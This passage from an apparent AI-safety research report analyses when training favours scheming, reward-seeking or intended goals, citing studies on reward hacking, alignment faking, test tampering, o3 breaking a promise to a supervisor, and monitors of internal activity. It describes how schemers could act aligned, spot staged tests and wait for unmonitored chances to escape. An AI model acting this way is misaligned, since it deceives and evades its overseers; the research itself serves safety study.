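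People who worry most about schemers tend to expect the extra reasoning that scheming requires to be only a small disadvantage. Carlsmith finds that plausible for the decision to perform well, but less so for checking whether there is a chance to escape. He compares the schemer to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state, where the police keep setting traps and control much of what the person knows. A schemer that thinks too much about escaping does worse at its task, while one that waits for an unmistakable opportunity may give humans time to bring AI under control. Sabotage is harder still, because a spy who sabotaged the Manhattan Project would have to act differently from other employees, while one who only pretended to be loyal would not.

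Carlsmith roughly estimates how much computation the initial decision takes. He imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs fewer than 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If the decision takes at least ten steps and the network must finish it before starting its task, the decision uses about 0.1% of the available computation. He also assumes that representing a concept such as honesty takes at most a millionth of the weights in a trillion-weight model, so a simpler goal saves at most 0.0001% of the weights. He concludes that the slowdown probably outweighs the simplicity benefit, but calls the calculation "very initial and hazy".

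The two percentages measure different resources, so comparing them assumes that computation and weights have a similar effect on performance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that 1% more of either would lower a language model's loss by 0.05%. If the loss is 2 nats per word, the schemer's reasoning raises it by 0.0001 nats, and the simpler goal lowers it by a ten-millionth of a nat. By the earlier estimate, detecting a reward gap of 0.0001 takes about 25 million pooled episodes, so detecting one a thousand times smaller would take about 25 trillion.

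Carlsmith applies a similar test to his own argument and thinks differences this small could easily be "in the noise" compared with choices such as when to stop training or how much room the model has to write out its reasoning. They might matter more early in training, when a weak model has less computation to spare.

The extra reasoning might not interfere with the schemer's work. A network might do this reasoning while it works on the task, or store the conclusion that it should perform well so that it needn't repeat the reasoning. Carlsmith notes that storing the conclusion could backfire, because once it produces good behaviour by itself, training might keep it and remove the long-term goal behind it.

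Carlsmith also considers whether schemers might be worse at their tasks because they don't care about them. If two people stacked bricks for a million years, one because she loves it and the other because he wants the pay to make paperclips, he would expect the enthusiast to do better, since she might develop tastes and habits suited to the work. But he doesn't put much weight on this argument, and people with purely instrumental motives often work very effectively.

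### Can developers make the cost larger?

An earlier essay, *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, compares simplified honest and scheming programs. The honest program stores knowledge of what its developers reward and acts on it. A schemer could store the same knowledge but first check whether it is still in training, which would make it slightly slower and more complex. Alternatively, a schemer could start each episode with only a very simple goal and work out everything else, which would make its code simpler but require more time to think.

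The essay mostly treats speed as an inductive bias and assumes that all these programs perform equally well. Its practical proposal would turn that bias into a reward gap. Developers would first give the network very little time to think, then raise the limit only until it performed well. A schemer that had to work everything out would run out of time and score worse. A schemer that only checks whether it is in training would be much harder to exclude, because its check could be very quick.

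The essay also reports Hubinger's objection that choosing the fastest network that fits the training data is similar to choosing the smallest, and that a network only just large enough to fit its data tends to do badly on new data. A very tight limit could therefore make the model less useful. The author replies that some time pressure saves computation without doing much harm.

Reasoning models write out long chains of thought before answering, which gives schemers much more time to think. *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* guesses that the extra time scheming takes doesn't matter for systems like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model trained by reinforcement learning. It proposes starting such a model's reasoning with a short passage of scheming, and predicts with 75% confidence that a similar amount of reinforcement learning wouldn't remove the scheming, even with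 a mild penalty for length.

That experiment would test the speed argument fairly directly. If the model kept scheming, that would show that scheming can survive training even though it slows the model down, but not that training would create a schemer in the first place. The author has lowered their estimate of the probability of scheming from about 25% to 15% for the first AIs able to speed up alignment research tenfold, partly on the grounds that models learn mostly benign habits of reasoning from human text. This reason and the related ones concern inductive bias and what the reward teaches, so the lower estimate doesn't depend on schemers being slower.

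### Saints, sycophants and schemers

The speed argument works against schemers only if honest behaviour earns as much reward as schemers could get by other means. When a model can exploit graders' mistakes, the intended goal may earn less than scheming.

Ajeya Cotra, writing on Holden Karnofsky's blog Cold Takes, compares people training an AI to an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to hire an adult to run it. *Saints* want to help the child. *Sycophants* want to please the child now or follow instructions to the letter, whatever happens later. *Schemers* want control of the company for their own purposes. The child can judge candidates only by their behavior, and all three types may perform well in the interview.

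In this report's terms, a saint has the intended goal and a sycophant is close to a reward-seeker, because it pursues human approval. If the evaluators always approved of the right action, saints and sycophants could be tied. But in Cotra's example, an AI financial adviser earns approval by making its customers money. A sycophant might put them into a Ponzi scheme that appears to give excellent returns, and it would then get more approval than a saint, which would refuse to do so.

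Cold Takes' *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* develops this into an argument from a reward gap. It describes a hypothetical, highly capable model called Alex, which learns many kinds of work from human feedback. Sometimes Alex knows its evaluators are wrong. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained it in the 1400s, Alex might have earned more reward by hiding evidence that the Earth goes round the Sun. A model is *playing the training game* if it does whatever earns the most reward, even when it knows its developers want something else.

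According to the essay, honesty can tie with this strategy only if training contains no situation where Alex could realize that deception would earn more. Better evaluators would remove some of these situations, but Alex could learn to exploit the mistakes that remained. If developers removed every such situation, the author is unsure which strategy Alex would learn but still thinks playing the training game is more likely.

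The size of the gap depends on how often a mistake makes dishonesty score higher, and by how much. Suppose this happens in 1% of tasks and a dishonest model gains a full point each time. The earlier formula, *D* = *q* × *c*, then gives a gap of 0.01 in favour of the dishonest model. If scheming also carries a speed penalty of 0.0001 in reward, a schemer that exploits the mistakes still scores 0.0099 higher than a model with the intended goal. Developers would have to reduce such mistakes to fewer than one task in ten thousand for the model with the intended goal to score higher.

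A model can often learn from a gap of this kind more easily than from a speed penalty of the same size, because the extra reward comes from particular tasks that the model may be able to recognize. But, as with the displaced cheese, the model has to produce the higher-reward behaviour before training can reinforce it.

As with the faulty tests discussed earlier, exploiting grading mistakes doesn't reveal a model's motive. Flawed grading may prevent a model from being consistently honest without making it think about reward.

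A strong inductive bias towards honesty could outweigh a small reward gap, but the Cold Takes essay calls it "dangerous and brittle" to rely on that bias when a salient alternative consistently earns more reward. This warning applies most to gaps that come up often and are easy for the model to exploit, and much less to a mistake so rare or obscure that training hardly ever rewards it.

### Flawed rewards in real reasoning models

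A reward gap can arise even when every answer is graded correctly. According to *Thinking about reasoning models*, DeepSeek-R1 tried to produce a final answer in training even when it had no idea what the answer was. Reward can encourage this. Suppose a model is stuck on 10% of questions and guesses correctly one time in twenty. If a correct answer earns a point, and a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance earns nothing, guessing raises the model's average reward by 0.005 points per question.

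The same essay mentions reports of more serious exploitation during the training of OpenAI's o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These reports suggest that production training rewards some unintended behaviour more than intended behaviour. They don't give the size of this reward gap, so they can't show how large a gap a model with honest tendencies could resist.

They are even weaker evidence about motives. The author argues that DeepSeek-R1, in its exploitation, never seemed to be working out the reward and then planning how to get it. For the other models, the author thought even the most worrying reasoning looked more like a strong desire to solve the task. On this view, most reinforcement learning teaches a model better ways to do its task and has little effect on why it tries.

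One commenter disputed this, citing an experimental OpenAI model that reasoned at length about what the reward might be in many different environments. The model's awareness of its situation reportedly increased during reinforcement learning. The author replied that the quoted examples came from environments designed to encourage rule-breaking, and therefore narrowed the claim to ordinary training environments.

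Knowing how the grader works should help a model earn more reward, but according to the essay, current AIs often don't know how developers will grade them. They would have to guess, which also takes skill, and a model that reasons from a wrong guess can do worse than one that just tries to solve the problem. The toy model of reward-seeking had this same uncertainty about the skill gap. Because of it, a flaw in the reward doesn't automatically give an explicit reward-seeker the advantage.

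### From an imperfect goal to the nearest good one

In the cases discussed so far, one goal gets more reward than another throughout training. A reward gap can also matter for a while and then disappear. In *Arguments for/against scheming that focus on the path that SGD takes* (SGD is stochastic gradient descent), Carlsmith considers how this might happen.

His *nearest max-reward goal* argument runs as follows:

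1. By the time a model understands that it is in training, its goal probably earns less than the greatest reward it could get with its abilities.
2. At that point, it knows enough to do well in training as a means to something else.
3. The easiest change that would let it earn the greatest reward is to give it a schemer's goal.
4. Training will therefore make it a schemer.

Step 1 requires a gap between the reward the model gets now and the reward it could get with a different goal. Suppose a model wants gold things but sometimes follows its curiosity and misses a coin. Training could increase its reward by removing the curiosity, or by giving it a long-term goal that makes it collect every coin in order to gain power later. If both changes lead to roughly the same reward, the gap explains why the model's goal changes but not which new goal it gets. Carlsmith notes that the argument works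 most naturally if training doesn't strongly favor any one of the goals that earn the most reward.

"Nearest" refers to the change that gradient descent would actually make. This is a problem for the argument, because gradient descent can't jump to a distant goal just because that goal would earn more reward. It makes many small changes, and each one has to improve the network as it currently is. If caring slightly more about the distant future doesn't increase reward until the whole scheme is in place, training may never start to strengthen that concern.

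If such a path exists, a schemer could be nearby because so many different goals lead to scheming. In Carlsmith's restaurant comparison, if Chinese restaurants greatly outnumber Mexican ones, the nearest restaurant is probably Chinese. But if all the Chinese restaurants are in the same distant neighbourhood, their number has little effect on how close the nearest one is. Schemer goals might be clustered in this way, because a model that cares only about the current episode would have to start caring about what happens afterwards to acquire any of them.

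Earlier training may also have brought the model close to a good non-schemer goal. A model that wants round gold objects wouldn't have to change much to want gold coins. If its goal is spread across many habits and impulses, nearly all of them may concern the task at hand, which would make it harder to redirect them all towards gaining power later. Carlsmith finds the argument worrying but doesn't think it settles which goal is nearest.

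The argument also requires slack to fall within a certain range. Suppose curiosity lowers average reward by 0.02, while the rewards of a schemer and a gold-seeker differ by 0.0001. Training must be strict enough for the 0.02 gap to affect the outcome, but not so strict that the 0.0001 gap does too. This is possible, but if slack is very high, training could leave the curious model unchanged, and if it is very low, the reward the schemer loses by being slower could decide where training ends up.

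In a related argument, the schemer closes the reward gap by changing its behaviour. Cotra imagines an AI that designs drugs and has come to want a deep understanding of physics and chemistry. This goal initially leads to good work, but sometimes the AI studies a fundamental question when it should be developing a drug. Training could correct this. But if the AI realizes what is happening before then, it may start acting exactly as a saint would to keep training from changing its goal. Training could then no longer use good behaviour to distinguish the AI's goal from a saint's.

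Whether training can prevent this depends on how long the gap lasts. Carlsmith suggests exposing bad goals before a model understands its situation, for example by penalizing the pursuit of power when it isn't useful for the task. But developers may not know when a model gains that understanding, and a language model may already be close to it after pretraining. Developers may also fail to think of the relevant goals, and a model could develop a dangerous one later.

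### How tightly does loss constrain training?

A more general objection applies to every argument that starts from a loss gap. In comments on Carlsmith's report, a critic writing as TurnTrout questioned whether imagining a program and deciding that it would have lower loss is enough to conclude that training will tend to produce it. Training changes an existing network a little at a time and doesn't compare every program that someone can describe.

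TurnTrout gave two examples from ordinary practice. Developers often stop training before loss reaches its minimum because further improvement isn't worth the computation. In *knowledge distillation*, a small network learns from the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible answers. The small network can reach a substantially lower loss this way than when it is trained from scratch until it stops improving, which shows that ordinary training missed better weights that were available.

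Hubinger replied that training selects for a combination of low loss and inductive bias, although researchers don't know the exact balance. To study it, they can ask which model has the lowest loss at a given level of bias, or which model the bias favours most at a given loss. TurnTrout found this more reasonable than talking about loss alone, but denied that we know training selects for that combination in the sense Hubinger's argument needs. Carlsmith considered the strength of the pressure an open question.

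The objection is strongest against the speed argument. The reward gap in that argument is a rough estimate for a hypothetical network, and nobody has shown that gradient descent could follow it. The objection also applies to the nearest max-reward goal argument, where a schemer might earn more reward but training might not be able to reach it. It is weaker when a model already exploits a faulty grader during training, because reinforcement learning can make that higher-reward behaviour more common without having to find a new program.

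### Which way the gaps point

The intended goal can be tied with one rival, behind another and ahead of a third. The following table gives the main comparisons.

| Pair | Kind of case | Direction of the gap | What decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal and a perfectly matched proxy | Exact tie | None | Inductive bias and chance |
| Intended goal and a reward-seeker, with flawed rewards | Gap, which may be large | Towards the reward-seeker if it can exploit the flaws | How often the flaws pay, whether the model finds them, and any bias towards the intended goal |
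| Reward-seeker and schemer | Tie or probably a small gap | Against the schemer if extra reasoning lowers its reward | Often inductive bias and earlier training, or the speed cost if slack is low enough |

For the last pair, training against visible scheming may not help much. The talk *Can you just train models not to scheme?* explains that a model may be truthful only because it is being tested.

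If grading becomes accurate, the reward-seeker gains nothing from looking for mistakes, and thinking about the grader could slow it down slightly. The gap might then disappear or even favour the intended goal.

### Changing the premise halfway

An argument can seem stronger than it is if it treats two goals as tied in one step and gives one of them more reward in the next. Here is an example:

1. A schemer behaves exactly like a model with the intended goal throughout training, so reward can't separate them.
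2. Graders sometimes make mistakes, and the schemer exploits those mistakes to earn more reward.
3. Training therefore favours the schemer, and developers can't correct this by changing the reward.

Step 1 describes an exact tie, but the schemer in step 2 behaves differently from an honest model whenever it exploits a grading mistake. Suppose an honest model loses a full point to grading mistakes in 1% of tasks, and scheming carries a speed penalty of 0.0001. The honest model averages 0.99, and a schemer that exploits every mistake averages 0.9999. Training favours this schemer, but developers can reduce or reverse its advantage by finding those tasks and correcting the grades.

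If the schemer instead gives the honest answer every time, correcting the grades won't separate it from the honest model, but it also no longer gains from the grading mistakes. With the same speed penalty, it averages 0.9899, slightly less than the honest model. If its extra reasoning has no penalty, the two models are tied, and inductive bias and chance have to explain why training would produce the schemer.

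Even the schemer that exploits every mistake isn't necessarily the most likely result of training. A reward-seeker could exploit the same mistakes without the schemer's extra reasoning and average a reward of 1. Showing that a schemer gets more reward than an honest model doesn't show that it gets more than every other model.

Reassuring arguments can make a similar mistake with slack by assuming that training is too imprecise for a 0.01 advantage from bad grading to make a model dishonest, but precise enough for a 0.0001 speed cost to eliminate schemers. Slack that hides the larger gap should normally hide the smaller one too, especially when the smaller one is spread over every task. An inductive bias towards honesty could make both outcomes possible, but then the bias would be the main reason training didn't produce schemers, and the argument would need evidence for it.

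## How to tell which case holds, and what each calls for

Someone making an argument about scheming can assume a tie or has to defend the claim that there is a gap, depending on facts about training that developers can partly check. It helps to start with all the models that a training signal doesn't rule out.

### Every model within a tolerance of the best

Statisticians call this range a *Rashomon set*. For a class of models *F*, a loss *L* and the best model *f*₀ in the class, it is

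*R*(ε) = {*f* in *F* such that *L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*₀) + ε}

where the tolerance ε is zero or more. The name comes from a film by Akira Kurosawa in which, as *Same Error, Different Function* (2026) explains, several coherent stories coexist and none is definitive.

Two exactly tied goals have the same loss, so any tolerance ε includes both in the set or neither. If two goals differ in loss by *D* and the better one has the lowest loss available, the worse one enters only when ε reaches *D*. A tolerance of zero therefore keeps exact ties and excludes the worse goal however small the gap. It also keeps some pairs that aren't tied, such as two image classifiers that each mislabel a different picture.

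In practice, researchers use a positive tolerance because, according to *Can we Agree?* (2023), a very low one can leave the set empty. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (2018) avoids an empty set by comparing every model with a chosen reference model, which always belongs to the set. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) measures loss on the training sample, so two goals can both belong to the set because the sample contained no case that distinguishes them.

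The set shows which models remain possible, but not which one training will produce. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) stresses that equally good models can have quite different inductive biases, and so behave differently on data unlike the training data. Nobody can list the whole set for a neural network, so the usual substitute, described in *Partial Order in Chaos* (2021), is to train many models and keep the good ones. This finds the models that training tends to reach, but can miss others that fit just as well.

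### Looking for a case that separates the goals

The most direct test is to take two specific goals and search the training inputs for one where the goals call for different actions. A single such input rules out an exact tie, and if the two actions earn different reward, there is usually a loss gap between the goals.

Finding no distinguishing cases is weaker evidence than finding one. If such cases make up a share of 3/*N* of the inputs, a random sample of *N* has about a 5% chance of containing none. A sample of 100,000 with none therefore suggests that the share is below about 0.00003, but a run of ten million episodes could still include 300 of them.

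The search also works only for goals that someone has thought of, which in the yellow-line maze left out the two colour grids.

The intended goal and reward-seeking are especially hard to separate this way, because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards what the developers want. Only an input that the grader gets wrong can distinguish them, and developers would already have fixed any such errors they knew about. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore changed what the model believed about the grader.

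Researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards some behaviour *f* and the developer prefers the opposite, and the other copy's documents said the reverse. The *grader gap* is how much more often the first copy does *f*. In one test, a model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. A late checkpoint of OpenAI's o3, from before any safety training, broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time when they said the grader rewards honesty.

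To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained one model to flatter the user, another to flatter the grader and a third to flatter OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, each model consistently sided with the party it had learned to flatter. Another model that had learned to cheat on tests had an average grader gap of 86 points on a question of coding style, compared with 33 for the original model.

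However, a capable model may recognize the set-up as a test. In one transcript, a model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that. The method also can't distinguish a model that wants reward for its own sake from a schemer that wants it as a means to another goal. And it measures which goal a model has learned, but not whether reward or inductive bias produced that goal.

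### Training again and training longer

Developers can also repeat the training with different random seeds and compare the results on inputs unlike the training data. This comparison does not reliably distinguish a tie from a gap, because runs can agree when there is a tie and disagree when there is a gap. Scimeca and colleagues' networks nearly all chose colour although the cues were exactly tied, because they shared a bias. In the simulations with two options, some runs did badly although one option was better.

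Repeated runs are more informative if the developers change one thing between them. They can give some group of training inputs more weight, which leaves exactly tied goals tied. If more runs then end with one of the goals, that suggests the group contains cases that distinguish the goals, though the new mixture may also have made one goal easier to learn. Or they can leave the data alone and change the bias, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues did by adding copies of the grid that marked the dish. If the result changes, any gap was too small to determine the result by itself.

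Another check is to train for longer and see whether one goal gains. Under Bayes' rule, a gain would indicate a gap, but under ordinary gradient ascent the larger of two tied policies also gains on the smaller while training removes a third, worse policy. Developers can reduce this confusion by waiting until the average reward has levelled off. In the mixture model, the shares of tied policies then stop changing, while even a small gap keeps shifting them. Even then, weight decay can move a network between solutions that fit equally well, as in grokking, and a penalty for leaving the reference model can stop a higher-reward goal from gaining further.

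The o3 experiment shows how hard such a trend is to interpret. An earlier version of the model broke its promise 40% of the time under one set of documents and 24% under the other, a difference of 16 points that later grew to 78. Reward-seeking may have earned more reward during that training, or the two goals may have earned the same and reward-seeking extended an early lead while o3 was unlearning other mistakes. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing how much reward each behavior earned during training.

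### Breaking a tie with new data

Carlsmith's mundane adversarial training is the obvious way to break a tie such as the one between gold coins and gold things in general. If developers put easily reached gold cupcakes in 5% of episodes, and a model loses one point whenever it goes for them, the tie becomes an average gap of 0.05 points.

New data often break one tie but leave a narrower one. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on a set of recipes where 20% were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest were harmless dishes without fish. The harmless recipes count against a model that is harmful everywhere, but not against one that is harmful only around fish. The trained model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt described a user bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were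 misaligned.

They found the same with insecure computer code mixed into ordinary helpful conversations. At every mixture up to 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to standard questions less than 0.4% of the time. But a model trained on only 20% insecure code gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time when asked to answer in a format that resembled code. Such cues could also still bring out misbehaviour after later training on up to 10,000 of the harmless conversations.

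This remedy has a deeper problem against a reward-seeker. When developers add a new situation and grade it correctly, a reward-seeker that anticipates the grade does what the developers want and earns full reward. Apart from any reward lost by thinking about the grader, a model with the intended goal can earn more than the reward-seeker only where the reward-seeker misjudges how it will be graded. Højmark and colleagues therefore expect that a wider range of training situations may not remove reward-seeking.

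### Changing the bias with a prompt

If no data can separate the goals, developers can try to change which one the model tends to learn. *Inoculation prompting* does this by asking for the unwanted behaviour during training and leaving the request out afterwards.

In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. A model trained on these answers without any added instruction picks up both habits. When the researchers added "You always speak in Spanish" to every training example and removed it for testing, the model answered in English but still often used capitals. Adding an instruction about capitals instead had the opposite effect.

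The instruction adds a candidate to the tie, because "speak Spanish when told to" now fits the training data as well as "always speak Spanish" does, and the model could already follow such an instruction. Tan and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, in which the instruction makes the Spanish less surprising and so reduces the pressure on the model to change in general.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, tested a more important near-tie. They trained a small model on problems where the user's answer was always right, so always agreeing with the user and agreeing only when the user was right led to the same verdict. Without inoculation, the model learned to confirm wrong answers too. Most instructions that told it the user was correct reduced this. In the four experiments where they could compare prompts, those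 that drew out more of the unwanted behaviour before training tended to work better, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90. But small changes in wording mattered, and "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much less well than "Behave as if the above solution is correct".

The method can also work in reinforcement learning. *Countdown-Code* (2026) used arithmetic tasks in which a model could tamper with the test. Two Qwen models trained with an inoculation prompt cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but almost never after the prompt was removed.

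Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, rewarded a 70-billion-weight Llama model for cheating on coding problems with faulty tests, which made it misbehave in unrelated situations too. When the prompt described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, but it misbehaved elsewhere about as little as models that had never learned to cheat. They note that Golechha and colleagues tested this technique, called inoculation, and found no measurable benefit on the models they used.

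Because inoculation relies on a tie, it can leave the model with a habit of misbehaving under certain prompts. Dubiński and colleagues found that prompts similar in form to the inoculation prompt could trigger misbehaviour, even if they meant the opposite. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the model had written its own training examples or when the examples included reasoning.

### Teaching the specification first

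Developers can also change the bias before fine-tuning begins. In *model-spec midtraining*, which Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, a model first learns from synthetic documents about a *specification*, a written account of how it should behave and why. Developers then fine-tune it on example responses. Jose and Stastny describe a case where the documents linked certain cheese preferences with pro-American values, and training a model in one of these traits then brought out the other. Examples about cheese contain no information about politics, so the documents must have determined how the model generalized.

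de la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested how well the method lasts. They took two models that Li and colleagues had fine-tuned to follow a philosophy of impermanence, one of them with midtraining first, and trained both further on unrelated, harmless examples. At its worst point, the model without midtraining had lost 88% of its improvement on tests of self-interested misbehaviour, while the midtrained one had lost 39%. These figures come from a single run of each. Some erosion is unsurprising, because nothing in the later data rewarded the behaviour. A goal that prevails in a tie through bias alone has no reward to protect it when the bias changes again.

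De la Fuente and Conmy also tried a much simpler way of giving a reason. A small model that learned to put its answers to mathematics problems in a box did so for only 10.3% of other questions. When each training answer also included the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%. The stated reason may not explain the whole increase, since a neutral sentence about the question belonging to a larger set raised the figure to 62.5%, and they can't say why.

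Documents seem to work less well against a strong existing bias. Jose and Stastny wrote roughly 56,000 documents presenting cheating on tests as compatible with good behaviour, trained the Llama model on them, and then rewarded it for cheating. The model spoke well of cheating, even when challenged, yet ended up more misaligned than without the documents. Its runs scored 0.37 to 0.55 on a combined measure, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs without them. When another set of documents linked cheating to judging actions by their consequences, learning to cheat made the model reason that way more often. They conclude that documents on this scale can add a new association but can't override an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment.

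A larger test was also discouraging. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* describes training one model about the size of o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs behaving well, and another on documents about AIs behaving badly. It followed the approach of Tice and colleagues, using stories and articles instead of a specification. The two models differed on questions close to the documents. But after reasoning training, their average scores on realistic tasks did not differ significantly from each other or from those of a model trained on neither set.

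### Making a small gap count

When a gap already exists and favours the intended goal, developers can work on the reward signal by training for longer, using larger batches or a lower learning rate, and grading more consistently. Showing the rare distinguishing cases more often is usually much more effective, because it widens the gap. Raising the share of mazes with displaced cheese from one in ten thousand to one in ten widens it from 0.0001 to about 0.1. The number of episodes needed to detect the gap then falls from 25 million to 25, by the earlier formula for pooled episodes. The extra mazes should be new, since a network might memorize a hundred old ones. Minimax regret training automates the search for such cases.

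Where weight decay or a penalty for diverging from the reference model outweighs the gap, developers have to weaken the penalty or widen the gap. Before doing either, they should check which goal earns more reward, because both measures help whichever goal that is.

If it's unclear whether the goals tie exactly or differ slightly in loss, adding correctly graded cases that distinguish them is the better first step, since it can help in both situations.

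### Situations that nobody can stage

New data can open a gap only if the model sometimes mistakes a staged situation for a real one. Suppose developers fake a schemer's cue in 1% of episodes. If the schemer falls for one fake in a thousand and loses a full point each time, the gap is 0.01 × 0.001, or 0.00001. Detecting a gap that small by pooling episodes would take about 2.5 billion episodes. If the schemer never falls for a fake, the gap is zero, however many fakes the developers add. Better models may spot more fakes, which could shrink the gap.

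Developers may also be unable to grade the situations they most care about. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) tried to get a model to behave as if it were under stricter oversight than it had in training. They attached a description of the evaluator to each training example, and after training they described a better evaluator than any in those examples.

In one experiment, a model judged whether a user's answer to a simple sum was right. It earned 1 point for rejecting a wrong answer and *s* points for accepting one, where *s* measured how easily the evaluator could be swayed and ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in training. If the values were evenly spread, accepting a wrong answer earned 1 point on average, the same as rejecting it. A model that saw no description of the evaluator would therefore earn about the same by being honest as by always agreeing. If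 the model saw a description, it could learn to reject wrong answers when *s* was below 1.

Harris and colleagues then told the model that *s* was zero, a value that was not in its training data. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions and 47.6% for one trained with shuffled descriptions. Only six of the nine runs learned to use the description, so a developer who trained only once could easily have got a model that didn't. In a second experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with their slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It gave even-handed answers 64.8% of the time, compared with 49.8% without labels, but the original model, which had not been trained on the slanted articles, scored 82.0%.

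This approach addresses only part of the limit. Training contained no examples with *s* at zero, so inductive bias still determined how the model extended the pattern. The approach may help where the developers' grading is too weak, but a schemer waits for a situation with no effective oversight. Until then, the schemer could follow the description of a strict evaluator as readily as an honest model would. Rewarding a model for adapting to its evaluator might even encourage reward-seeking.

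The remaining options are to change the bias, as with inoculation or midtraining, and to look inside the network. Inspection has an advantage over behavioural tests because a schemer has to keep checking for its cue, and that checking may be detectable inside the network even while the schemer's outputs match those of an honest model. Early monitors of this kind exist. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Anthropic that a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected awareness of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes. However, an honest model may also be aware of a grader, so detecting that awareness doesn't establish the model's motive.

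Developers would also have to inspect the particular network they mean to use. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes one arbitrary member of the Rashomon set, and that another training run could produce an equally good model that works differently inside. It proposes restricting the set during training to models that people can interpret. If developers instead penalized whatever a monitor detected, they would break the tie between an honest model and a schemer the monitor detects, but not the tie with a schemer it misses.
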